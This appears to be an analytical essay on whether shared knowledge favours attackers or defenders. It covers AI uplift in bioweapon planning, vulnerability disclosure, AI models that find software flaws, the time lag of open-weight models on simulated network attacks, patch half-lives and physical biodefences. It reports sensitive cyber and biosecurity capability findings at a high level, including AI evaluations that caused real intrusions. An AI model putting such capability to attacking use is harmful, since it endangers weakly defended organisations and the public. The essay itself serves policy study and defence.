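AI companies have run their own trials, in which participants write plans but do no laboratory work. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that participants who used its Claude Opus 4 model to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background do this, and released it with stricter safeguards. The groups were small, and the trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans.

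In June 2026 Anthropic went further, writing in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a company has reason to play down dangers that might delay a release, and some reason to advertise how capable its models are.

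The statement concerns a different kind of attacker from the Hong trial, so the two findings are compatible. According to a University of Cambridge analysis, the value of AI depends on the stage of the work and on what its users can already do. An organisation with trained staff can recognise a wrong answer and act on a right one. Aum had the resources to be such an organisation, and a model might have given its isolated scientists the second opinion they lacked, but their leader could still have ignored it.

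The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes the newest developer study. A small number of novices wrote plans with either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help, but it also reported a large outlier, and the sample was too small to show or rule out a difference. The company has begun trials in real laboratories.

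### The same barriers for defenders

A vaccine developer also needs practical skill, equipment and a team that shares what it learns. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Reading a published finding is therefore not enough for defenders to develop a vaccine quickly.

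But defenders already have laboratories, trained staff and legal access to materials. They can hire openly, ask colleagues abroad what went wrong, and publish their failures. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange counts this access and openness as defenders' one advantage in biology, while attackers have several. It also strengthens Peter Swire's argument for publishing the 1918 influenza genome, because the ratio of well-meaning to malicious readers is even higher among people who have a laboratory than among readers in general.

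If tacit knowledge matters, efforts to keep weapons knowledge from attackers should cover experienced scientists as well as published research. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and other governments set up a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. The scientists' experience was worth more to a weapons programme than anything in print, and steady work gave them a reason not to sell it.

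Defenders' advantage will shrink if AI gives attackers skills that defenders spent years acquiring, unless defenders gain at least as much from it. Moulange complains that many defenders have had worse access to the best models than ordinary paying customers. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on early detection, vaccines and treatments. Its statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing, model access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

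Moulange also wants randomised trials of how much AI helps professional defenders, like those researchers have run on students. Without them, a government has a rough estimate of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory but has to guess how much it helps its own vaccine scientists.

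## Who gains when attackers and defenders hold the same knowledge

Few readers of a biology paper have the laboratory skill to act on it. Far more people can act on a report of a software flaw, and both the program's maker and an intruder can start work the same day on an ordinary computer. Software has also been attacked and repaired thousands of times, which makes it a better test than biology of whether shared knowledge helps defenders more than attackers.

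### Why investment can favour attack first and defence later

Older definitions of the offence-defence balance treat it as a fixed ratio between the attacker's and defender's spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, then $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their technology stays the same. A wall along half a border achieves little, because an army can walk round the end, but a wall twice as long closes the border. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the German army attacked through the gap in 1940.

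They apply the idea to "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a program contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them, and defenders find and repair D, each searching at random. The number of zero days that attackers can expect is then

S = A × (N − D) / N

The fraction (N − D)/N is the chance that the defenders missed a given flaw. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers can expect 9 zero days. If each side finds 50, they can expect 25. But if each side finds 90, the number falls to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. Extra effort by both sides therefore helps attackers until each has found half of the flaws, and helps defenders after that. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they discover. Later, the defenders' repairs cover most of what attackers find.

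Hunting for flaws helps defenders much more when they can find most of them. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little from the hunt, because attackers would probably never have found the same flaws. He is right when defenders repair only a small share. If a system has 100 flaws, repairing one reduces the number of usable flaws an attacker can expect to find by only 1 per cent. Once defenders have repaired 99, an attacker has to find all 100 to expect a single usable one.

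The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, although programmers do so all the time. If they add flaws faster than defenders remove them, defenders never reach the second half of the curve. A shorter version of the argument in War on the Rocks predicts more confidently that the defender will eventually discover every flaw. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but if both use the same AI tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automated searching is ambiguous. In the long run, they expect it to favour defence if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

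In other contests, more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. If both sides fire 10, 2 missiles get through on average, and if both fire 100, 20 do. The attacker keeps gaining because defenders can't cover the whole sky with interceptors. In software, defenders can catch up because the number of flaws is limited and a repaired flaw normally stays repaired.

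### Whether the balance changes, and whether there is only one

Some people doubt that new technology changes the balance between attack and defense much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Deaths in war, as a share of population, show no clear long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to aircraft. This may be because every attacker also has to defend something. Hackers need secure computers too, so a tool that makes attacks easier also threatens the people who use it.

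*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* calls the lack of a trend in war deaths interesting but argues that deaths do not measure the balance. In the First World War, for example, defence was strong on the Western Front and millions still died. The graph of war deaths also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes tenfold or larger swings look modest, and even a swing that later reverses could be a catastrophe.

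The internet's apparent stability has a similar weakness as evidence. Companies put valuable things online only if they think they can protect them, so if defences had been weaker, there would have been less online commerce to attack. In encryption, the balance probably did shift toward defenders. During the Second World War, teams of mathematicians could read some of the enemy's best codes. Now anyone can download encryption that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly.

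Other critics deny that there is one balance to measure. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that asking which side has the advantage makes sense only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iranian uranium centrifuges. Breaking into a network is often cheap, but causing precise physical damage requires knowledge of the machinery. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so the attackers needed expensive human spying as well as programmers. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Her longer article, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, adds that any estimate must include how much each side values success,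 since an attacker who badly wants the result may still launch an expensive attack.

The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* discusses a related case, in which two countries could each attack the other. Suppose it costs the first country three times as much to attack the second as it costs the second to defend itself, while it costs the second only a sixth as much to attack the first as it costs the first to defend itself. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Because the result is below 1, the pair favours attack, and both countries have a reason to strike first. The country that is easy to attack may feel safer if it strikes before its rival does.

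The essay also warns that a defence against one opponent can help another. If a country seals its borders against an army, a third country might no longer fear that a biological weapon used against it would spread back to the third country's own people. This is a useful objection to treating any technology as simply "defensive", as Buterin's d/acc sometimes seems to do. The objection is weaker for a software patch, which closes the same flaw to every attacker.

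Experts also disagree about which side AI will help more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes a decades-long debate in which scholars appear to lean towards offence having the advantage. Maschmeyer (2026), in *Deception and Detection*, expects AI to help defence more, because models are good at the pattern recognition defenders depend on and bad at the creative deception attackers need. His argument applies better to intruders who must stay hidden in a guarded network than to searching for flaws, which requires little deception.

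### Copying a patch and delivering a vaccine

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers and defenders. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have learned it anyway. It therefore most helps those skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Defenders benefit only if they can turn the finding into a solution and get it to the people who need it.

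On these criteria, software flaws are good candidates for disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding flaws themselves, so secrecy provides limited protection.

A new virus may fail each of these tests. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV after some forty years of work. Even when they develop a vaccine quickly, somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose, whereas a software company can copy a patch a billion times for almost nothing. Regulators authorised the first widely used Covid vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. By the end of 2021, nearly 60 per cent of the world's people had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten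 had.

Before Peter Swire defended the publication of the 1918 influenza genome, he explained why openness suits some fields better than others. Public code helps defenders because its flaws are hard to hide and many programmers can help repair them. However, an army that published the locations of its land mines would learn little from outsiders. The 1918 genome lies between these cases because outsiders could work on it but could not simply install a repair.

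Some security flaws resemble software flaws but can't be fixed with a software update. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only completely effective fix was to stop using master-key systems, which meant building managers had to physically replace their locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another research group would soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to do so, they make that expectation true. The first step in the case for shields can be self-fulfilling in the same way when people use it to justify their own research. It is a better argument when the expected rival is a hostile government that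 no agreement among scientists could influence.

Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers were applying rules from computer security without checking whether they suited AI. When OpenAI delayed the release of its text-writing model GPT-2 in 2019, critics replied that defenders needed access to the tools that attackers would use. But defenders can't protect the public from convincing false text by issuing a patch, as they can for a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software.

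### How the dispute over disclosure was settled

Computer security arrived at its rules for disclosing flaws after a long dispute. In the early 1990s, software makers often ignored researchers who reported flaws privately. Some researchers responded with "full disclosure", publishing everything at once, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq. They argued that users could then protect themselves and that embarrassment would force companies to act. Their opponents said that detailed reports gave working attacks to people who could never have found the flaws themselves.

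In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than fourteen hours. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but the worm could spread because so many owners hadn't installed it. That October, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, blamed the publication of attack details, which he called "information anarchy". Researchers could answer that Microsoft had sold the faulty software, and both sides were partly right.

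Most of the industry settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, then publishes the details once a patch is ready or the deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles such reports, announced a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, chose 90 days in 2014. The deadline gives the company a reason to repair the flaw, because its customers will eventually learn of it. Publication also lets outsiders check the repair, which permanent secrecy would prevent.

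Coordinated disclosure is the normal practice, but some governments keep flaws secret for their own use. Slayton warns that this leaves a country's own hospitals and power stations exposed. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows attack tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. In May the WannaCry worm used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch in March, 59 days before the attack, and the worm mostly hit organizations that had not installed it.

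A software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Once the patch is published, attackers can try to exploit the flaw before users install the fix, even if the person who found the flaw keeps the details secret. Defenders in biology don't have quite the same problem, because a vaccine need not reveal how anyone made the virus more dangerous.

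### AI systems that find flaws

AI has made the search for flaws faster. Google used an AI system to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the bug was fixed before the faulty version reached users. In August 2025, the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, tested whether automated systems could also repair flaws. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

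The Firefox browser provides better evidence of what defenders have fixed in practice. In early 2026 its maker, Mozilla, fixed 22 security flaws that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found. It next reported fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Specialists had already spent years searching the browser for flaws. But the number of fixes cannot show how many flaws remain, or how many of the fixed ones an attacker would have found.

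The same models have become better at attacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then exceeded the new projection.

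Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their products first. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and that more than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched when it announced the scheme. If the company's own count is roughly right, the main limit on defence had become the time people needed to check, write and install repairs.

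OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Both companies are using managed access to give defenders a head start, but they decide which defenders get access.

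A defender with access to a tool may not be able to use it well. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the British science department (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes work to find out how leading models can safely help defend government systems, because tests on artificial networks provide limited information. Testing can also be dangerous, and in 2026 AI cyber evaluations caused several real intrusions.

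Research incentives may also favour attack. Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 AI security papers on attacks and 518 on defences. At security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one. An attack paper needs only one successful attack on one system, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks on many systems. Companies keep some of their defences secret, so the count probably understates defensive work.

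### What a five-month head start is worth

The head start ends when attackers can get a similar model without the restrictions. This is easiest with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The developer can't monitor the model's users or withdraw it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that two leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on 70 short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. None of the simulated networks had human defenders trying to stop the attack, so the tests can't show whether Maschmeyer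 is right about deception.

If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, an open model five months behind the newest closed model would be reliable on tasks about half as long. But AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the jump in April 2026.

A later test suggests that they had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that this newer open-weight model performed significantly below the most recent leaders. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US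 models by a wide margin* says the results fit the earlier estimate of four to seven months.

The gap may also be shrinking on some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any problem in one difficult set. Closed models solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. The closed models were still more reliable on the hardest tests.

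How much defenders gain from the delay depends on how fast they install repairs. If the unpatched share of systems halves every h days, the share still unpatched after t days is

U = 0.5^(t/h)

With a head start of five months, or 150 days, U is about 18 per cent if the half-life is 60 days and about 56 per cent if it is 180 days. Measured half-lives are close to these round numbers. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined a US government list of flaws that attackers had already used, and found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of them once a patch was available. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, reported a median of 174 days for flaws on the same list that year. Verizon's data came from organisations that already used tools to manage their flaws, so its figure probably describes the better-prepared ones.

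The table shows the share of systems that would still be unpatched after head starts of different lengths, counting a month as 30 days.

| Head start | Half-life of 55 days | Half-life of 174 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 22% | 62% |
| 5 months | 15% | 55% |
| 7 months | 7% | 43% |
| 10 months | 2% | 30% |

Even at the faster rate, about 48 per cent of systems would still have been unpatched when WannaCry struck after 59 days. The 150-day head start is also shorter in practice, because the calculation assumes that every patch is ready on the first day. If defenders need two months to find the flaws and write repairs, only 90 days remain for installing them, which leaves 32 per cent of systems unpatched at the faster rate and 70 per cent at the slower one.

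A single half-life also fails to account for the slowest owners. With a half-life of 55 days, only 1 per cent of systems would be unpatched after a year, but Verizon found that about 8 per cent of the flaws were still open. One mix that fits both of Verizon's figures is 85 per cent of systems with a half-life of 45 days and 15 per cent with a half-life of 400 days. With that mix, 20 per cent of systems would be unpatched after 150 days, and more than half of those would be in the slower group.

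### Why slow-patching organisations lose most

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these slow organisations "trailing-edge". Such organisations run old software, employ few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This figure probably overstates good practice, since a company can have a policy and not follow it.

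Slow patching changes the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which counts a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In reality, a repair protects only the computers whose owners install it. If g is the share of systems that have the patch in time, and both sides find x of the N flaws, attackers can use on average

S = x × (1 − g × x/N)

flaws against each system. The next table takes N as 100. Its last two columns use the shares patched after a five-month head start at the faster and slower measured rates.

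| Flaws found by each side | Everyone installs the patches | 85% install them in time | 45% install them in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 29 | 39 |
| 75 | 19 | 27 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 15 | 55 |

More searching eventually helps defenders in the first two columns of results, but never in the last. The turning point comes when each side has found N/(2g) flaws, which is more than exist if g is less than one half. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help attackers at every level of effort when a group of organisations installs fewer than half of its patches in time. Mozilla's 271 repairs protect people who update Firefox, but they may harm people who don't, because attackers can study the repairs.

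Many of these organisations understandably neglected security because attackers had better uses for their time. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled labour limited the number of attacks more than any shortage of vulnerable targets. A small firm with little worth stealing could be safe because breaking in would take an expert more time than it was worth.

AI changes that calculation. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the 32-step simulated attack, or $2,000 of labour at an assumed $100 an hour. An attempt by GLM-5.2 cost about $46, although it stalled partway through. If a criminal could expect to make $500 from a human expert's attack on a small firm, paying the expert $2,000 would lose money. If a model cost $46 and succeeded only a tenth as often, the expected return would be $50, just enough to make the attack worthwhile. The criminal could then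 repeat it against thousands of firms.

Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that the danger to weakly defended firms is no longer remote. TechInformed quotes the British and American institutes as calling it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. The leading companies that received early access to Mythos Preview have stronger defences. Firms with the weakest defences were the least likely to get that access and have the fewest staff who could use it.

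Murphy and Stone report that companies often spend more on security after an attack, but by then customers may have lost private data or a hospital may have cancelled operations. The company rarely pays for all of that harm, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Slayton sees most failures of cyber defence as failures of management, which suggests a cheaper remedy than another tool for finding flaws. If a supplier installs updates automatically, even a firm with no security staff can patch quickly. This is harder for hospital equipment and factory controls, where an untested update might stop a machine that people depend on.

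## Defences that do not require knowing how to attack

An automatic update can protect a small firm even if nobody there understands the flaw it repairs. The designers of some physical defences don't need to understand the attack either. A filter that removes fine particles from the air catches a new virus as readily as an old one. Such defences are called threat-agnostic because they work without anyone knowing which weapon or pathogen an attacker will use.

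This kind of defence is most useful in biology, where attackers otherwise have several advantages. Moulange, drawing on work by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine, and that one vial of pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can also choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and keep trying, while defenders must prepare for all of them. A good filter makes the choice of pathogen matter much less, and if people own one before the attack, the speed of the outbreak matters less too.

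The online essay *The Four Pillars* argues that lists of likely pathogens will always leave something out. Most would have omitted mirror bacteria, for example. But every pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, so a barrier can work against one that nobody thought of.

### Three tests

A defence largely avoids the dual-use problem if nobody has to create or study a new weapon to build it, its published design does little to help anyone defeat it, and it works against threats that nobody has foreseen. Moulange quotes a similar check suggested by Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Before developing a technology, Matheny asks how long a rival country, or a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources, would take to turn it into a weapon.

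| Defence | Does building it require a new weapon? | Does publishing the design help an attacker? | Does it work against unforeseen threats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | No | Very little | Yes, if the threat is airborne |
| Air filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light | No | Very little | Yes, if the threat is airborne |
| Untargeted sequencing | No | Somewhat, by showing where nobody is looking | Mostly, if the pathogen has DNA or RNA |
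| Stockpiles | No | Somewhat, by showing what is missing | Depends on the contents |
| Broad vaccines | Sometimes, for testing | Yes, by showing what the vaccine targets | Only within a family of pathogens |
| Refuges and bunkers | No | Somewhat, by showing where they are | Yes, if the danger eventually passes |
| Food without sunlight | No, but some factories are dual-use | Very little | Yes, if industry still works |
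| Seed and knowledge archives | No | Depends on the contents | Yes, for recovery |
| Space habitats | No, but rockets are dual-use | Very little | Yes, once they can survive alone |

### Respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes. Its protection factor is the concentration of particles outside divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means that 1 per cent gets in. *The Four Pillars* gives these rough figures:

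| Type | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 respirator | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric half-mask, with a flexible facepiece and replaceable filters | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that supplies filtered air | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |

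Elastomeric masks cost no more per day than N95s because people can reuse them for months. They also protect better, which might be decisive in a severe pandemic. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) reports an analysis that found N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

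The RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of what a country would need. It assumes a nearly worst-case airborne pathogen and estimates what would keep about 16 million vital American workers, such as power-plant operators and hospital staff, healthy until a vaccine is ready. If infections double every 3.43 days, half of those workers would catch the disease within 79 days of the first infection among them.

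Their model treats a workplace as a room in which infected people exhale pathogens and air cleaning removes them. The amount in the air levels off when the two rates match. For the most exposed workers, the requirement is

P_in × P_out × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

Here P_in is the protection factor for air a worker inhales, P_out is the factor for air an infected colleague exhales, and λ is the number of times per hour that ventilation replaces the room's air or cleaning has the equivalent effect. If both people wear masks with a factor of 200, the masks contribute 200 × 200 = 40,000, and 2.5 air changes an hour supply the rest. Many elastomeric masks have a valve that lets exhaled air out unfiltered, so this level of protection requires models without one.

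The result depends heavily on how well the masks fit. The factor of 200 comes from a laboratory test of simulated work. American regulators assume a factor of only 10 for a half-mask, because they want a figure that nearly all wearers will reach. With a factor of 10 in each direction, the room would need 1,000 air changes an hour, which is infeasible.

The requirement is also less strict than it looks. It allows the most exposed workers to inhale an average of one infectious particle each over the whole outbreak. If particles arrive at random, about 63 per cent of those workers would inhale at least one, which the study assumes is enough to infect them. Cutting that share to 10 per cent would take nearly ten times as much protection. However, the study's pathogen is deliberately extreme, and most workers would be exposed to much less of it.

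At $25 to $50 each, 16 million masks would cost $400 million to $800 million, not counting storage and replacement. It is unclear how often they would need replacing. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grant-making at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that such masks last 20 years in storage. Patel and colleagues, following manufacturers' instructions, give five to ten years for the facepiece and two to five for the filters. Snyder-Beattie also said that a donor could protect Norway for $50 million. That is about $9 a person, well below the bulk price in the RAND study, which Open Philanthropy helped fund.

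Evidence from actual use shows more modest benefits. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Masks and Respirators for the 21st Century* (2021) concluded that well-made, properly worn masks and respirators give the wearer limited but real protection. In a large trial in Bangladesh during the Covid pandemic, researchers promoted masks in some villages, which raised proper use from about 13 to 42 per cent. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by roughly 10 per cent. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, and most people still went without, so it provides little evidence about how well good respirators would work if nearly everyone wore them. Snyder-Beattie expects people to be more careful if a disease is much deadlier than Covid, as people in some Asian countries were during the SARS outbreak.

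Patel and colleagues know of no evidence that the United States has enough valveless masks. In 2021, the national stockpile tried out a programme to buy and distribute some. The National Academies noted in 2019 that reusable respirators were standard in many industries but rare in health care, where workers would need them most in a pandemic.

### Cleaner air

Air cleaning protects people who have taken off their masks or never had them. A fan pushes air through filters, which trap particles. Patel and colleagues calculate that the United States would need about 10 million portable units, each cleaning 1,200 cubic metres an hour, to supply 2.5 air changes an hour to every vital workplace. The units would cost $500 million to $1 billion in total, based on a cheap design that people can build from a household fan and furnace filters.

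Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes. Older lamps shine above people's heads because their light can hurt skin and eyes. A newer kind, far-UVC, uses a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the outer layer of the skin, so it could shine directly on occupied space. It produces some ozone, and researchers are still studying its long-term safety.

At a Lima hospital, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Of the animals that breathed untreated air, 35 per cent caught tuberculosis, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were running in the ward. The benefit is harder to see when people move around, because lamps in one room can't prevent infections caught in another. A randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear drop in respiratory infections on its main measure, though a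 secondary analysis found a modest one.

*The Four Pillars* also suggests filling rooms with a vapour of triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that kills microbes in the air. American factories already make enough of it to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously. The essay describes it as very safe to breathe but recommends more studies, which seems wise before millions of people spend months exposed to it.

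Few buildings have any of this. In 2023 the American association of heating and ventilation engineers published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but compliance is mostly voluntary. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2022) had already called for better protective equipment and for measures to suppress transmission inside buildings.

### How two weak measures can stop an outbreak

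Neither masks nor clean air has to be perfect. Suppose that each infected person passes a disease to six others. The outbreak shrinks if each case leads to fewer than one new case, so people must cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/6, or about 83 per cent. Two measures that each cut it by 60 per cent will do, because

6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.96

This assumes that the measures work independently, that people use them, and that they cover every route by which the disease spreads. For example, if each measure blocks 75 per cent of transmission where it is used, but people use it in only 80 per cent of the encounters where the disease could spread, it cuts transmission by an average of 60 per cent (0.75 × 0.8).

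| Situation | Share of transmission left | New cases per case |
|---|---|---|
| The measures are independent and cover every route | 16% | 0.96 |
| Use of each falls from 80% to 70% of encounters | 23% | 1.35 |
| The same 80% of encounters have both measures, and the rest have neither | 25% | 1.5 |
| A quarter of transmission happens at home, where nobody uses either | 37% | 2.2 |

The situation in the third row is a realistic worry, since a workplace where people don't wear masks may also have no air filters. In the last row, the outbreak grows quickly even though both measures work perfectly well everywhere else.

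Even the first row leaves no margin for error. At 0.96 new cases per case, one infected traveller would lead on average to a chain of 25 cases before the outbreak died out. A third independent measure of the same strength would cut new cases per case to 0.38 and the average chain to fewer than two cases. This is a good reason to combine several cheap measures instead of perfecting one.

The share of infections a filter prevents depends on how heavy the exposure is, as well as on the share of particles it removes. In a common model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the number of infectious doses inhaled. If someone would otherwise inhale ten doses, a filter that removes 60 per cent of the particles leaves four, and the chance of infection falls only from nearly 100 to 98 per cent. If they would otherwise inhale a tenth of a dose, the same filter lowers the chance from 9.5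 to 3.9 per cent. Weak measures therefore help much less when exposure is heavy, which is why hospital staff need better masks than shoppers do.

### Detecting a disease nobody is looking for

People won't wear masks against a disease they don't know about. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified it, because years usually pass between infection and serious illness. An airborne virus with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone was alarmed. Ordinary tests would miss it, since they look for specific known pathogens.

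Untargeted, or metagenomic, sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without choosing a target in advance. Software searches the results for signs of engineering, or for a sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, as it would in an outbreak. Patel and colleagues propose taking nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day and sampling toilet waste from aircraft at ten large airports. They estimate that each system would cost roughly $130 million a year.

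One proposal is to raise an alarm before 1 per cent of the population has caught the disease. It assumes a very fast outbreak in which infections double every 1.6 days, so the alarm would come only about nine days before half the population had caught it. A factory cannot make 16 million masks in that time, so early warning of such an outbreak is useful only if the equipment is already near the people who need it. *The Four Pillars* assumes a slower outbreak, with infections doubling every three days, and aims for at least a month's notice. That requires detection when about 0.1 per cent of people have been infected.

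The developers can begin testing the system without a dangerous pathogen. Patel and colleagues suggest adding simulated sequences to the data, then mixing viruses that infect only bacteria into swab or wastewater samples already collected. Publishing the design reveals some gaps. Swabs and wastewater may miss a disease that spreads through blood, and sequencing can't detect a prion, an infectious protein with no genes. But an attacker can't easily hide a disease that must spread through the air to cause harm. Moulange counts detection and methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to its source among the few biological technologies that favour defence. Tracing may deter an attacker who fears retaliation.

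The alarm would create a difficult decision, because a government cannot tell from a new sequence how deadly the pathogen is and might have to act while nobody seemed ill. So far the systems are small or incomplete. The United States has national programmes that test wastewater and air travellers, mainly for known pathogens. In January 2025 Britain announced a plan to sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. This would be a large test of the method, but it would not catch a disease before people fell ill.

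### Stockpiles

A stockpile supplies respirators between the first alarm and the time when factories can meet demand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* reports that the American national stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022. If 50 million essential workers each used one a day, that supply would last less than 11 days.

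The number of people who need protection is uncertain. RAND's *Personal Protective Equipment Prioritization and Demand* (2026) gives a range from 5.3 million to 85.7 million workers, depending on which jobs count as vital and which can be done from home. A supply of 540 million masks would last over three months for 5.3 million workers, but about six days for 85.7 million. Giving each worker in the larger group a $25 reusable mask would cost about $2.1 billion.

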